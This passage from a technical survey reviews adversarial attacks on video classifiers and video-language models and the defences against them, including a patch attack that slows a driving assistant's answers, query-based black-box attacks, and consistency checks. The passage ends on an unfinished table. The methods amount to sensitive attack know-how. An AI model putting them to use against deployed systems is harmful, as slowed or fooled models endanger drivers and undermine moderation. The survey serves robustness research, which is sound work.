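On P3D, a comparable universal perturbation added to the UCF101 videos' own frames succeeded only 20.7% of the time. But on HMDB51 the attack almost always fooled one I3D model and almost never the other, though the two differ only in the image network underneath. This makes it hard to predict how the attack would do on a new model, and the transfer tests confirmed this. The researchers built ending cards on five models at a time and tried them on the sixth. The success rate was 77.6% on the LSTM model, 59.0% on P3D and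 39.5% on I3D with ResNet, but 20.8%, 6.4% and 2.0% on the other three.

The attack suits uploads, where someone may be able to add an end card without changing the content, but not continuous streams, which have no end. All the tests were digital, and the added frames were always part of the clip the model read. On a long video, a sampler that takes a few dozen frames could miss a short card, though the uploader can make the card last longer. Chen and colleagues also anticipated a consistency check and showed that they could make the card's internal features resemble those of ordinary frames, with a somewhat lower success rate.

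### Patterns that stay the same in every frame

A flicker would probably stop working when a video-language model samples frames. A model that samples 25-frame-per-second video once per second receives only every 25th step of the pattern, in an order the attacker never optimised, and shuffling was enough to remove most of the flicker's advantage over chance. A pattern that is identical in every frame avoids this problem because it is present whichever frames the model samples and wherever the clip begins.

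Most later universal attacks add the same perturbation to every frame. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) is an exception. It uses a sequence of perturbations, built on image models, that can be applied at any offset and to clips of any length. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) adds one perturbation to every frame to mislead models that locate objects, with a penalty that favours simple, regular patterns. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) also adds one perturbation to every frame, but targets models that trace an object's outline through a video.

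### Making a video-language model answer too slowly

*VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed pattern to video-language models to make them take too long to answer, an aim the classifier attacks didn't have. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a model that produces hundreds of words when it should say "Yes" occupies the hardware for many seconds. The paper's example is a driving assistant that has to decide whether a human should take the wheel.

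The attack replaces a small square of pixels in every frame, usually in the bottom right corner, with the same optimised patch. Tang and colleagues train the patch on a set of public videos with full access to the target model. The training objective rewards a long, repetitive target text, with extra weight on its first tokens. It penalises the probability that the answer opens with "Yes", "No" or the token that ends it, and the probability of that ending token over the next several steps. Once trained, the patch needs no further computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, lists the attack as white-box with a universal patch.

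The table gives the average time per answer without and with the patch. BDDX and D²-City contain driving footage, and VideoSimpleQA contains general questions that the researchers rewrote as yes-or-no questions.

| Model | BDDX | D²-City | VideoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 1.12 → 9.38 s | 0.70 → 4.90 s | 2.72 → 9.69 s |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.16 → 15.57 s | 0.73 → 10.66 s | 1.22 → 6.86 s |
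| Video-LLaVA-7B | 0.38 → 11.47 s | 0.38 → 6.64 s | 1.05 → 12.67 s |

On BDDX, Qwen3-VL's answers grew from 2 tokens to 395. The paper's summary gives the rise in latency as "more than 15×", but 15 seems to be the number of seconds added, not the multiple. The patch added 15.4 seconds to an answer that had taken 0.16 seconds, a nearly hundredfold increase. The delays would probably have been even longer if the researchers had not limited every answer to 512 tokens.

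The exact size of the effect is uncertain because three experiments in the paper, which use Qwen3-VL on BDDX with what appear to be the same default settings, produced average answer lengths of 173, 395 and 487 tokens. Even the shortest average means a delay of almost 7 seconds.

### Why a patch might survive when noise does not

Tang and colleagues argue that frame sampling and pooling act as a low-pass filter, so faint noise spread over the whole frame is lost in the averaging. A patch concentrates a large change in one place, so the few visual tokens that cover it carry a strong signal to the language model. If Qwen3-VL-4B divides frames into 32 × 32 pixel squares, as the larger Qwen3-VL-Plus does, the default patch of 96 × 96 pixels fills about nine of them. Averaging the tokens for those squares wouldn't remove the pattern.

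Tang and colleagues adapted two older faint-noise attacks from image models, but these barely changed the length of the answers. The ablation tests seem to support this result. Replacing the pixels produced answers of 173 tokens, while adding faint noise produced answers of 2, the same as no attack. A smaller patch of 48 × 48 pixels still produced 95 tokens, and one of 224 × 224 produced 308. When the model took 8 frames instead of 16, the answers were longer, averaging 371 tokens. Sparse sampling does not protect the model here because every remaining frame contains the patch.

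But these tests don't isolate concentration as the cause. The noise could change pixel values only slightly, while the patch could take any pixel value, so the patch was also much stronger. Diffuse noise had already worked on video-language models. In *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) lengthened answers about fourfold on two video datasets with a perturbation they describe as imperceptible. Like the patch, it lowers the probability of the ending token, but it also makes the features of neighbouring frames less similar, which makes it harder for the model to form one coherent description. Tang and colleagues compared their patch with the image version of this method, not the video version.

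The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each video, which isn't practical on a live stream, and a fourfold increase is small next to what the patch achieved. The evidence supports the claim that noise carried over from image attacks works poorly on these models while a strong fixed patch works well. It doesn't show that sampling and pooling remove faint perturbations in general, so a defender can't count on them to do so.

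The universal patch was also less effective on video unlike its training data. With LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a patch trained on BDDX produced 487 tokens on D²-City, which is also driving footage, but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA. Tang and colleagues report no results for a patch trained on one model and used on another.

### The simulated car

For the driving test, Tang and colleagues fed a continuous stream to the model through a buffer of recent frames. The system handles one request at a time, so a slow answer delays the next one. If a new request arrives every Δt seconds and answer t takes τ_t seconds to generate, the total delay D_t is

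D_t = τ_t + max(0, D_{t−1} − Δt)

If a request arrives every second, no queue forms at the normal 0.16 seconds per answer. At 15.57 seconds per answer, the first answer comes 15.57 seconds after its request, the second 30.14 and the third 44.71. The researchers count a safety violation when the delay leaves a driver less than the 2.72 seconds needed to regain control. If 10 seconds were available, the model would have 7.28 seconds to answer, and on BDDX all three patched models take longer than that on their first answer. The queue grows partly because of the design, since a sensible system would drop outdated requests, but the first answer would be just as late in such a system.

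The tests were simulated, with software inserting the patch into each frame before the model received it. A sticker on a real road sign would change in size, angle and brightness as the car approached, which the tests didn't cover. They did vary the patch's position, and a patch placed at random still produced 104 tokens. The patch is visible because it replaces part of the picture, although Tang and colleagues expect that few people would notice it in a corner.

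A strict limit on answer length would remove most of the delay. At the speed implied by the BDDX results, about 0.04 seconds per token, ten tokens take less than half a second. But the patch is also trained to suppress "Yes" and "No" at the start of the answer, so the shortened answer may contain no decision. The system could instead force the model to choose between the two words, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether the model chooses correctly when the patch is present.

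## Attacking a video classifier through its answers alone, 2019 to 2024

Most of the attacks so far rely on gradients computed from a model's weights, which commercial classifiers rarely expose. In principle, an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries instead, but a video contains so many numbers that this seemed to require far too many. Image attacks of this kind took 10,000 to 100,000 queries, and in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019), Jiang, Ma and colleagues expected videos to take about a hundred times as many. By 2021, an untargeted attack on a short clip typically took a few thousand queries.

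### Estimating a gradient from queries

Let L(x) be a loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as the model's probability for the correct label. The clip x has d colour values. The attacker draws a random direction u, which is a list of d numbers from a standard normal distribution, and queries the model with x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference between the two answers, divided by 2σ, approximates the slope of L along u. Multiplying u by this slope gives a vector that equals the true gradient g on average. The attacker repeats this for n random directions and takes the mean:

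ĝ = (1/n) Σ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] uᵢ

Many of the attacks below use a version of this estimate called natural evolution strategies (NES), which takes two queries per direction. Measuring the slope for each colour value separately would take 1.2 million queries for one step on a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so each term contains a little of the gradient and a lot of irrelevant movement. The expected squared error is

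E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((d + 1)/n) ‖g‖²

so the number of queries must grow in proportion to d to keep the relative error constant. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values and the 16-frame clip has 602,112, exactly four times as many. With 48 directions, or 96 queries, the squared error is about 3,100 times the gradient's own squared length for the image and 12,500 times for the clip.

This can also be expressed as the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When n is much smaller than d, the similarity is roughly √(n/d), or 0.018 for the image and 0.009 for the clip. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.0030 on 32-frame clips with 96 queries. The formula gives 0.0032 if their frames were 224 × 224.

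An attack can still work with an estimate this poor, because the errors at different steps partly cancel while the small correct component adds up. The clip's extra values also help the attacker, because the same L∞ limit allows twice the l2 change it allows for the image. A step changes the loss by roughly its l2 length times the gradient's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Going from the image to the clip halves the cosine and doubles the permitted length, so the change in loss stays about the same if the gradients are equally long.

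This may be why the forecast of a hundredfold increase was too pessimistic. Jiang and colleagues tried the plain method, with a separate estimate for each pixel, on I3D. On UCF101, 98% of untargeted attacks succeeded, in 11,571 queries on average, and 96% of targeted attacks succeeded, in 104,986. Image attacks needed about as many queries.

### Correcting an image model's gradients

Attackers tried to reduce the number of queries further by searching fewer dimensions. If the search covers only m dimensions, and these contain a share s of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is roughly √(s·n/m). A random choice of m dimensions contains a share m/d, which brings the cosine back to √(n/d). The smaller search is therefore more efficient only if s is greater than m/d, so each method relies on a guess about where the gradient is concentrated.

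Jiang and colleagues' method, V-BAD, takes its guess from image models. Each step works as follows:

1. The attacker passes every frame through three public image networks and computes the changes that would disrupt their features, keeping only the signs.
2. Each frame's pattern is cut into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.
3. With 48 queries to the video model, the attacker estimates one weight for each patch. A negative weight reverses the patch's pattern.
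4. The weighted pattern gives the direction of a small step, and the process starts again.

A 32-frame clip has 2,048 patches, so the attacker estimates 2,048 weights instead of several million pixel slopes.

The image gradients were almost useless before correction, with a cosine of −0.0003. Correction raised it to 0.0047, and the plain method would need about 230 queries to match V-BAD's result with 48. The average number of queries per successful attack on I3D fell from 11,571 to 3,642 for untargeted attacks and from 104,986 to 60,687 for targeted ones. On a frame encoder with an LSTM, the average for untargeted attacks fell from 12,628 to 784. That encoder was an image network similar to the ones that supplied the gradients, which probably explains the larger reduction.

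Targeted attacks need more queries partly because the attacker sees only part of the classifier's output. V-BAD receives only the top label and its probability, so it can't see the target label's probability unless that label is already on top. The attacker therefore starts with a video of the target action and gradually moves it towards the original video, checking that the top label doesn't change.

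### Searching fewer frames and regions

*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* restricts the search to key frames and to salient regions within them, usually the foreground. It builds on Opt-attack, an image method that needs only the predicted label. The attacker picks a video with a different label and moves from the original clip towards it until the predicted label changes. The attacker then tries to reduce the distance travelled, again by testing random changes of direction.

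To find key frames, the attacker removes the perturbation from one frame at a time and checks whether the clip still fools the model. Frames where this makes little difference are dropped first. A standard saliency detector picks the regions to perturb without querying the model.

Choosing regions reduced the number of queries more than choosing frames did. On UCF101 and C3D, the median for untargeted attacks was 17,998 queries with Opt-attack, 16,292 with key frames and 12,940 with key frames and regions. In targeted attacks, choosing frames raised the median from 207,945 to 313,229, because about 40% of the queries were used to search for frames. Adding regions lowered it to 167,217. One-frame attacks had shown that a few positions can be far more vulnerable than the rest, but an attacker without gradients has to use queries to find them.

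*Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020) trains an agent to choose frames based on the attack's results. The agent, a recurrent network, gives each frame a probability of selection. Its reward is higher when the attack succeeds with a smaller perturbation, and slightly lower when the attack takes more than 15,000 queries. With a limit of 30,000 queries, this attack fooled C3D on 86% of UCF101 clips using 9,402 queries on average, compared with 79% and 13,610 for the heuristic attack. On HMDB51, its success rate was 98%, compared with 78% for the heuristic attack, but it used more than twice as many queries on average (24,949, compared with 11,871).

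A simpler agent, which learned to choose frames without feedback from the target model, needed 8,368 queries on UCF101 and 10,728 on HMDB51, with success rates of 83% and 94%. The feedback therefore didn't reduce the number of queries, though it usually made the perturbations smaller. Targeted attacks succeeded only 32% to 41% of the time within 60,000 queries. The evidence for this method is also weaker than for the others, because Li, Aich and colleagues could not replicate its results (*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, 2021).

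### Noise that moves with the picture

Random noise drawn separately for every frame is unrelated to the movement in the video. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) links the two. It estimates how each part of the picture moves and uses that movement to look up values in a random noise pattern, so pixels that move in the same way get the same noise. The motion estimates need no queries, and one version comes directly from the data that video compression already stores.

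The attack also carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. An existing image attack did this too, so the two reductions in queries can be separated. All four methods below attacked I3D on UCF101, with perturbations limited to 0.03 of the pixel range. Each failed attack counted as 60,000 queries.

| Method | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New estimate at every step | 23,531 | 69.2% |
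| Estimate carried over | 10,590 | 89.1% |
| Estimate carried over, noise follows motion | 4,748 | 98.0% |
| V-BAD | 8,819 | 97.0% |

Each change roughly halved the number of queries needed. To test whether real motion mattered, Zhang and colleagues kept the moving regions but replaced the motion values with random ones. On a subset of UCF101, this raised the average from 6,876 queries to 13,773.

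The comparison with V-BAD is less fair, because Zhang and colleagues' attack uses the model's raw scores for all classes and tries to close the gap between the two highest. When the researchers used a loss based on probabilities instead, the number of queries on the same subset rose from 6,876 to 13,217 and the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. An attacker who receives the top two probabilities unrounded can still recover the gap, since it equals the logarithm of their ratio. The attack might lose some of its advantage if it received only the more limited feedback that V-BAD uses.

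Li, Aich and colleagues proposed GEO-TRAP, which draws one random noise frame, then shifts and scales it to make the noise for each frame of the video, using three random numbers per frame. The noise isn't tied to the motion in the video. This method reduces the number of random values from T·H·W·C to H·W·C + 3T. For 16 frames at 112 × 112, that is 37,680 instead of 602,112, and only 48 more than if the same noise were repeated on every frame.

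Li, Aich and colleagues compared GEO-TRAP with the motion-guided attack on four models, with a perturbation limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the average number of queries on UCF101, counting failed attacks, with success rates in brackets. The TPN model analyses actions at several speeds.

| Model | Noise follows motion | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| C3D | 14,336 (81.6%) | 11,490 (86.2%) |
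| SlowFast | 4,673 (97.2%) | 1,547 (98.8%) |
| TPN | 20,369 (75.8%) | 17,716 (76.1%) |
| I3D | 7,400 (94.4%) | 4,887 (97.4%) |

On the Jester gestures, where a model has to follow movement, GEO-TRAP fooled SlowFast every time, with an average of 521 queries. The paper suggests that noise that moves in a regular way disrupts how the model processes motion, and that simpler transformations work better because they have fewer parameters to search. The second explanation doesn't fit all the results, and the type of movement evidently matters more than the number of parameters. On I3D and UCF101, shifting alone took 9,078 queries, while shifting and scaling together took 4,887 despite having more parameters. Scaling alone took 3,755.

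### Changes that people can see

All these attacks try to keep the pixel changes small. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) drops that requirement and changes the colours and textures of the whole video. It picks a style image with colours close to the original's, so that skin doesn't turn green. For a targeted attack, the image must also look like the target action to the classifier, and checking this takes about 300 queries. Style transfer then redraws every frame, with a penalty for inconsistency between neighbouring frames. If the restyled video doesn't fool the model, the attack continues with NES, limiting further changes to 5% of the pixel range.

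More than half of the restyled UCF101 videos fooled C3D immediately in the untargeted test. StyleFool needed 3,811 queries on average, compared with 24,202 for NES without restyling. In targeted attacks capped at 300,000 queries, restyling raised the success rate from 62% to 100% and cut the average number of queries from more than 209,847 to 65,066.

In an online survey of 160 people, 51% of responses to the altered videos were "natural", compared with 57% for the originals. The low figure for the originals suggests that the survey wasn't very sensitive, so the result is weak evidence that nobody would notice the changes. But someone who uploads a video to a moderation system may only need viewers to understand it, and a colour filter doesn't prevent that.

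Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LogoStyleFool*, confined the visible change to a logo. Viewers are used to logos in the corner of a video, so the change can be noticeable without looking suspicious. The attack first generates style images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Reinforcement learning then chooses a logo, style, size and position, with penalties for large logos and for distance from the corner. Earlier patch attacks that relied on reinforcement learning alone had a limited set of options and did poorly at targeted attacks, so the attack adds a final stage that optimises the pixels inside the logo.

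These attacks still need a probability along with the label. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) needs only the label. It uses differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate patches and selects among them. According to *LogoStyleFool*, the patches this method produces in targeted attacks are large enough to interfere with the video's content.

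### Which query counts are comparable

The next table shows the attacks' results on UCF101, with success rates in brackets. Each attack's results come from the paper that introduced it, except for Opt-attack's, which come from the heuristic attack's paper.

| Attack | Target model | Feedback | Untargeted queries | Targeted queries | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-attack | C3D | Label only | 17,998 (100%) | 207,945 (100%) | Median |
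| Heuristic attack | C3D | Top label and probability | 12,940 (100%) | 167,217 (100%) | Median |
| V-BAD | I3D | Top label and probability | 3,642 (100%) | 60,687 (98%) | Mean, successes only |
| Frames chosen by reinforcement learning | C3D | Top label and probability | 9,402 (86%) | 36,498 (32%) | Mean, apparently successes only |
| Noise follows motion | I3D | All class scores | 4,748 (98%) | – | Mean, failures included |
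| GEO-TRAP | I3D | Class probabilities | 4,887 (97%) | 76,708 (75%) | Mean, failures included |
| StyleFool | I3D | Top label and probability | 6,643 (100%) | 30,876 (100%) | Mean, failures included |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. Their 100% success rates mean little because the attack started from a video that already had a wrong label and had no fixed limit on the final perturbation. When Yan and colleagues capped the number of queries, the success rates were 74% for Opt-attack and 79% for the heuristic attack.

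The number of queries reported for the same attack varies widely between papers. Untargeted V-BAD attacks on I3D and UCF101 take an average of 3,642 queries in Jiang and colleagues' tests, 8,819 in Zhang and colleagues' and 10,437 in the *StyleFool* paper. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter perturbation limit, but the other two papers shared the same limit, so the difference between those two must come from something else, such as the trained model or the choice of clips. A gap of a few thousand queries between two rows is therefore not evidence that one attack is better.

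Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. In the *StyleFool* tests, which ran every attack on the same models, StyleFool took 36% fewer queries than V-BAD on I3D and 70% fewer on C3D. GEO-TRAP beat the motion-guided attack on all four models, and the motion-guided attack beat V-BAD on I3D. None of these papers compares GEO-TRAP with StyleFool, so it is unclear which needs fewer queries.

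### Whether a commercial service would notice

The *StyleFool* paper describes its cap of 300,000 queries as a stand-in for the limits of a commercial service, but its experiments attacked two research models, C3D and I3D. The other query counts here also come from research models, so none of these counts shows whether a live service would detect the attack.

At one query per second, GEO-TRAP's 4,887 queries take 81 minutes and its 76,708 queries for a targeted attack take 21 hours, a volume that could pass for normal use by a business customer. The content is much more suspicious, because the queries are thousands of nearly identical copies of one clip. A service could look for this by comparing each upload with recent ones, although an attacker with many accounts would be harder to catch.

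An untargeted attack on a moderation system can also expose the attacker, because the system labels every query correctly until the attack succeeds. Someone trying to hide a violent scene would first have to submit thousands of versions that the system recognises as violent, a pattern it could detect. A restyled video avoids this if it works on the first attempt.

The published query counts also assume very precise access. V-BAD and Yan and colleagues' attack test the model with changes of about a thousandth of the pixel range or less (roughly 0.3 of a step on the 0–255 scale), and about a millionth or less in targeted attacks (roughly 0.0003 of a step). An ordinary video file stores whole numbers, so rounding would erase most of these changes before they reached the classifier, and compression might remove more. Larger test changes would make the slope estimates less accurate. Rounded probabilities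 would cause a similar problem, and a service that returns only labels would force the attacker to use methods that need more queries.

The number of queries needed to attack a long video depends on how much of it the attacker needs to change. An hour of footage at 25 frames per second contains 5,625 clips of 16 frames. At StyleFool's average of 3,811 queries per clip on C3D, altering all of them separately would take 21 million queries. Hiding a 4-second scene, about six clips, would take roughly 24,000. This assumes the service returns a result for each clip or lets the attacker submit the scene by itself. If it returns only an average over the whole hour, a change in one clip's probability moves the result by 1/5,625 as much, which may be too little for the attacker to measure.

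## First defences for video classifiers, 2019 to 2025

Temporal consistency checks rely on the agreement between neighbouring frames in natural video, which most perturbations disrupt. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked clips made of a single repeated frame, and the optimised perturbation still differed greatly from frame to frame. Early defenders hoped such differences would reveal an attack even when each frame looked normal.

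### Rebuilding a frame from its neighbours

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, turned this idea into a detector. It works as follows:

1. AdvIT estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the frame under test.
2. It adds a little random noise to the flow, then moves the earlier frame's pixels along it. This produces a rebuilt version of the frame under test.
3. It runs the model on the real frame and on the rebuilt one.
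4. It scores how much the two outputs differ, using up to five earlier frames, and flags the frame if the score is high.

Rebuilding a frame tends to disrupt a perturbation tuned to its exact pixels. The model then gives the output the attacker wanted on the perturbed frame and a different output on the rebuilt one.

For action recognition, AdvIT checks a whole clip at once. It collects the model's scores for every action at every frame, converts them into one probability distribution P, and does the same for the rebuilt clip to get Q. The inconsistency score is based on

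KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames. Many of their detailed results are for tasks other than classification, such as detecting or outlining objects, and use the AUC, the probability that AdvIT gives a random attacked input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was close to 100% in most tests. For object detection, when the attacker could change pixels by 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, it fell to 83.5% if AdvIT used one earlier frame but was 95.2% if it used five.

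AdvIT doesn't alter the classifier's answers, so its drawbacks are false alarms and computing time. Checks take 0.03 to 0.4 seconds each. At 0.4 seconds, AdvIT can check only one frame in ten of a 25-frame-per-second video in real time.

The researchers also tried an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker looks for a perturbation e of the current frame x_t that produces the desired output y on both the real and the rebuilt frame, by minimising

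ℓ(g(x_t + e), y) + Σᵢ ℓ(g(rebuilt frame i), y)

Here g is the model, ℓ is the attack's loss, and the second term is averaged over 30 samples of the random flow noise. The detection rate stayed almost the same. However, Xiao and colleagues' objective keeps the earlier frames clean, so the attacker can change a rebuilt frame only by misleading the flow estimate, which is much harder than perturbing several frames together. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* found that a white-box attacker who has the input images can steer a flow estimate towards any desired result, but that flow networks resist universal perturbations.

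Other early detectors had more obvious gaps. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) detects attacks from inconsistencies between adjacent frames, then tries to remove the perturbation. Lo and Patel write in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) that this repair relies on clean neighbouring frames and that the method was tested only on black-box attacks. *PAT* (2021) trains a network to recognise adversarial frames and reports an AUC of 94.2%. It flags a video only if the network classifies at least three frames as adversarial, so an attack on a single frame should go undetected.

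### Perturbations that change smoothly

The clearest test of the central idea comes from attackers. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, built universal perturbations from procedural noise, the kind of formula that computer graphics uses to generate textures such as clouds. One version sums copies of a smooth noise function p at increasingly fine scales:

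N(x, y, t) = Σ p(x·2^l/λ_x, y·2^l/λ_y, t·2^l/λ_t)

The sum runs over integers l from 0 to a chosen limit. The wavelength λ_t sets how slowly the pattern changes over time. The attacker needs to choose only a few such parameters, using a surrogate model, and the pattern then lasts as long as the video.

Xie and colleagues ran AdvIT on this attack and three earlier ones. The ranges cover two models and two datasets.

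| Attack | AdvIT's AUC |
|---|---|
| Smooth noise, Perlin version | 54.2–61.2% |
| Smooth noise, Gabor version | 55.3–64.8% |
| Li and colleagues' universal perturbation | 97.2–98.7% |
| V-BAD | 97.3–99.7% |
| Heuristic black-box attack | 98.3–99.8% |

AdvIT detected the earlier attacks almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the smooth ones. At the researchers' detection threshold, it caught 10% to 22% of the smooth attacks, with false alarms on 2% to 5% of clean videos. Li and colleagues' perturbation is also universal, so universality alone doesn't explain the difference. The smooth attacks mostly escaped detection even though the attackers hadn't optimised the noise against AdvIT. Evidently, a consistency check detects inconsistent perturbations, and attackers don't need to use those.

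A perturbation that is identical in every frame might also get past AdvIT, but none of these papers tested this. With a fixed camera and little movement, rebuilding a frame would leave the pattern in place, and the model should give the same wrong output for the original and rebuilt frames. If an object moves, rebuilding would shift the pattern along with it, while the real pattern stayed still, so AdvIT might do better on moving cameras and busy scenes. Keeping the perturbation identical across frames weakens the attack. Hwang and colleagues found that a static perturbation left I3D with 17.9% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for an unrestricted one, and SlowFast with 27.5%, compared with 2.3%.

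The evidence on flicker is also indirect. *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (2020), an earlier version of Pony and colleagues' flickering paper, argues that detectors of unusual image patterns would miss the flicker because natural video fluctuates too. That is plausible for a smooth flicker, but one that changes colour abruptly between neighbouring frames could raise AdvIT's score.

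Later attackers have made consistency an explicit aim. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) reports that consistent attacks are harder to detect and more effective against a system that depends on the flow estimates. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) makes adversarial videos with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Its videos ranked first or second among the compared attacks on five measures of temporal quality, such as smooth motion. These results suggest that the videos would be hard to catch with a consistency check, but they aren't detection rates.

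### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, an inner attack finds a perturbation that raises the model's error, and the training then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the perturbed clip:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

An inner attack with five steps needs about five extra passes through the network for every ordinary training step. Videos make each pass expensive.

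Training on one kind of attack gives little protection against others. In Lo and Patel's tests on UCF101, a model trained on small changes to every pixel (PGD, an iterative white-box attack) classified 49.0% of videos correctly under that attack, but only 0.6% when the attacker altered a border around each frame. They thought that mixing attacks in training fails partly because of batch normalisation, the layers that rescale a network's internal features using their average and spread. Clean videos, faint noise and visible patches have different statistics, so one set of values fits none of them well.

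MultiBN has separate normalisation layers for clean videos, for attacks that limit the size or number of pixel changes, and for patch-like attacks. The three branches share all other parameters. A small second network estimates the type of input and weights the branches accordingly. The researchers trained MultiBN on PGD and a patterned rectangle, and also tested it on a patterned border and scattered altered pixels. It classified 34.8% of videos correctly both in clean form and under all four attacks, compared with 17.3% for the best alternative. Clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 74.2%. When the researchers chose the right branch by hand, clean accuracy was 83.7%, so the selection network accounts for much of the loss.

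The adaptive attack on MultiBN targeted the classifier and the selection network together, but it was weaker than the ordinary attack, which targeted only the classifier's answer. The ordinary attack was already white-box and included the selection network in its gradient. The main results used only five attack steps, though MultiBN also outperformed the alternatives in tests with other numbers of steps.

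Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, showed that an attack on video can look weak only because its step size is too small or too large. The best step size was about 0.2(ε + 1), where ε is the limit on the change to each colour value, so a limit of 8 gives a step of 1.8. They used this tuned attack to test their defences, but training with it gave worse results than training with a poorly tuned one. Clean accuracy was 28.8% instead of 64.1%.

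The table compares defences on UCF101. MultiBN's score is the share of videos correct in all five forms.

| Training method and model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack in the test | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 3D ResNeXt-101 (Kinfu and Vidal) | 92.3% → 64.1% | Tuned PGD, limit 8 | 2.4% → 23.3% |
| Gradually stronger attacks, 3D ResNeXt-101 (Kinfu and Vidal) | 92.3% → 61.1% | Tuned PGD, limit 8 | 2.4% → 29.2% |
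| MultiBN, 3D ResNeXt-101 (Lo and Patel) | 89.0% → 74.2% | Four attacks, PGD limit 4 | 0.0% → 34.8% |
| Fast training, Video Swin (Wang and colleagues) | 59.9% → 61.7% | AutoAttack, limit 16 | 2.0% → 37.3% |

The last row comes from *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The method generates each training perturbation in a single step. It also shifts fine detail between frames so that the model relies less on that detail, and penalises the model for answering differently on lightly and heavily altered versions of the same clip. Training took 115 minutes. The standard method took 372 minutes and reached only 40.2% clean accuracy and 22.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

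It is unclear whether the defence would also preserve the clean accuracy of a better classifier, since the undefended model scored only 59.9%. The paper's PGD results also look unreliable, because one conventionally trained model scored higher on HMDB51 under PGD (26.4%) than on clean videos (15.7%). The AutoAttack figures don't have this problem.

Kinfu and Vidal got much higher accuracy by placing a network that removes perturbations in front of the classifier. The two networks, trained together, scored 81.1% on clean videos and 63.8% under attack at a limit of 8. But they note that the attack didn't target the cleaning network, so this isn't a test against an attacker who knows the defence. The flickering attack, which they left out of training, reduced accuracy to 58.1%, compared with 42.3% for an undefended model.

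### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues found that action recognition models need little motion to classify a video. When they replaced each clip with one of its frames repeated throughout, four models still classified 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. The adversarial perturbations depended much more on frame order. Their defence therefore replaces short runs of frames with randomly chosen nearby runs, repeats this ten times, and combines the model's predictions.

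Shuffling reduced clean accuracy only slightly on some models. On videos that every model had classified correctly without it, accuracy fell to 97.7% for I3D, 95.9% for SlowFast, 90.8% for X3D and 88.1% for ir-CSN. The adaptive attack averaged its gradient over many random shuffles, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and left I3D with 97.6% accuracy and SlowFast with 94.8%. These figures should have raised suspicion, because an ordinary attack that ignored the shuffling was more effective, reducing accuracy to 94.1% for I3D and 89.1% for SlowFast.

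*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested the defence using expectation over transformation (EOT), which reduced SlowFast's accuracy to 3% on Kinetics-400, the dataset used in the original test. Across two models and two datasets, the adaptive attacks left accuracy at 2% to 13%. The defence had worked mainly against attackers who optimised for a single frame order.

Shuffling also can't remove a perturbation that is the same in every frame. Hwang and colleagues showed that these perturbations work on undefended models but didn't test them against the defence.

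### Purification by diffusion

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the video. Diffusion models suit this because they are trained to turn noisy images into natural ones. The defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both.

VideoPure adapts diffusion-based purification to 32-frame clips. It encodes the clip into a smaller representation and adds noise over six steps, applying the noise predicted for the first frame to every frame. This preserves the scene's structure better than independent random noise would. As the diffusion model removes the noise, each step produces an estimate of the clean clip. VideoPure pushes these estimates away from the input and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. The final label comes from a vote over the classifier's predictions for seven versions of the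 clip.

The next table gives accuracy on UCF101 with a perturbation limit of 4. The classifier is a non-local network, a convolutional model with attention-like layers. It classified all the selected videos correctly without an attack or defence. The TT attack combines gradients from several frame orders. DiffPure is an older image defence, used here with the same video diffusion model as VideoPure.

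| Defence | Clean | PGD, defence ignored | TT, defence ignored | EOT, defence known | Diffattack, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
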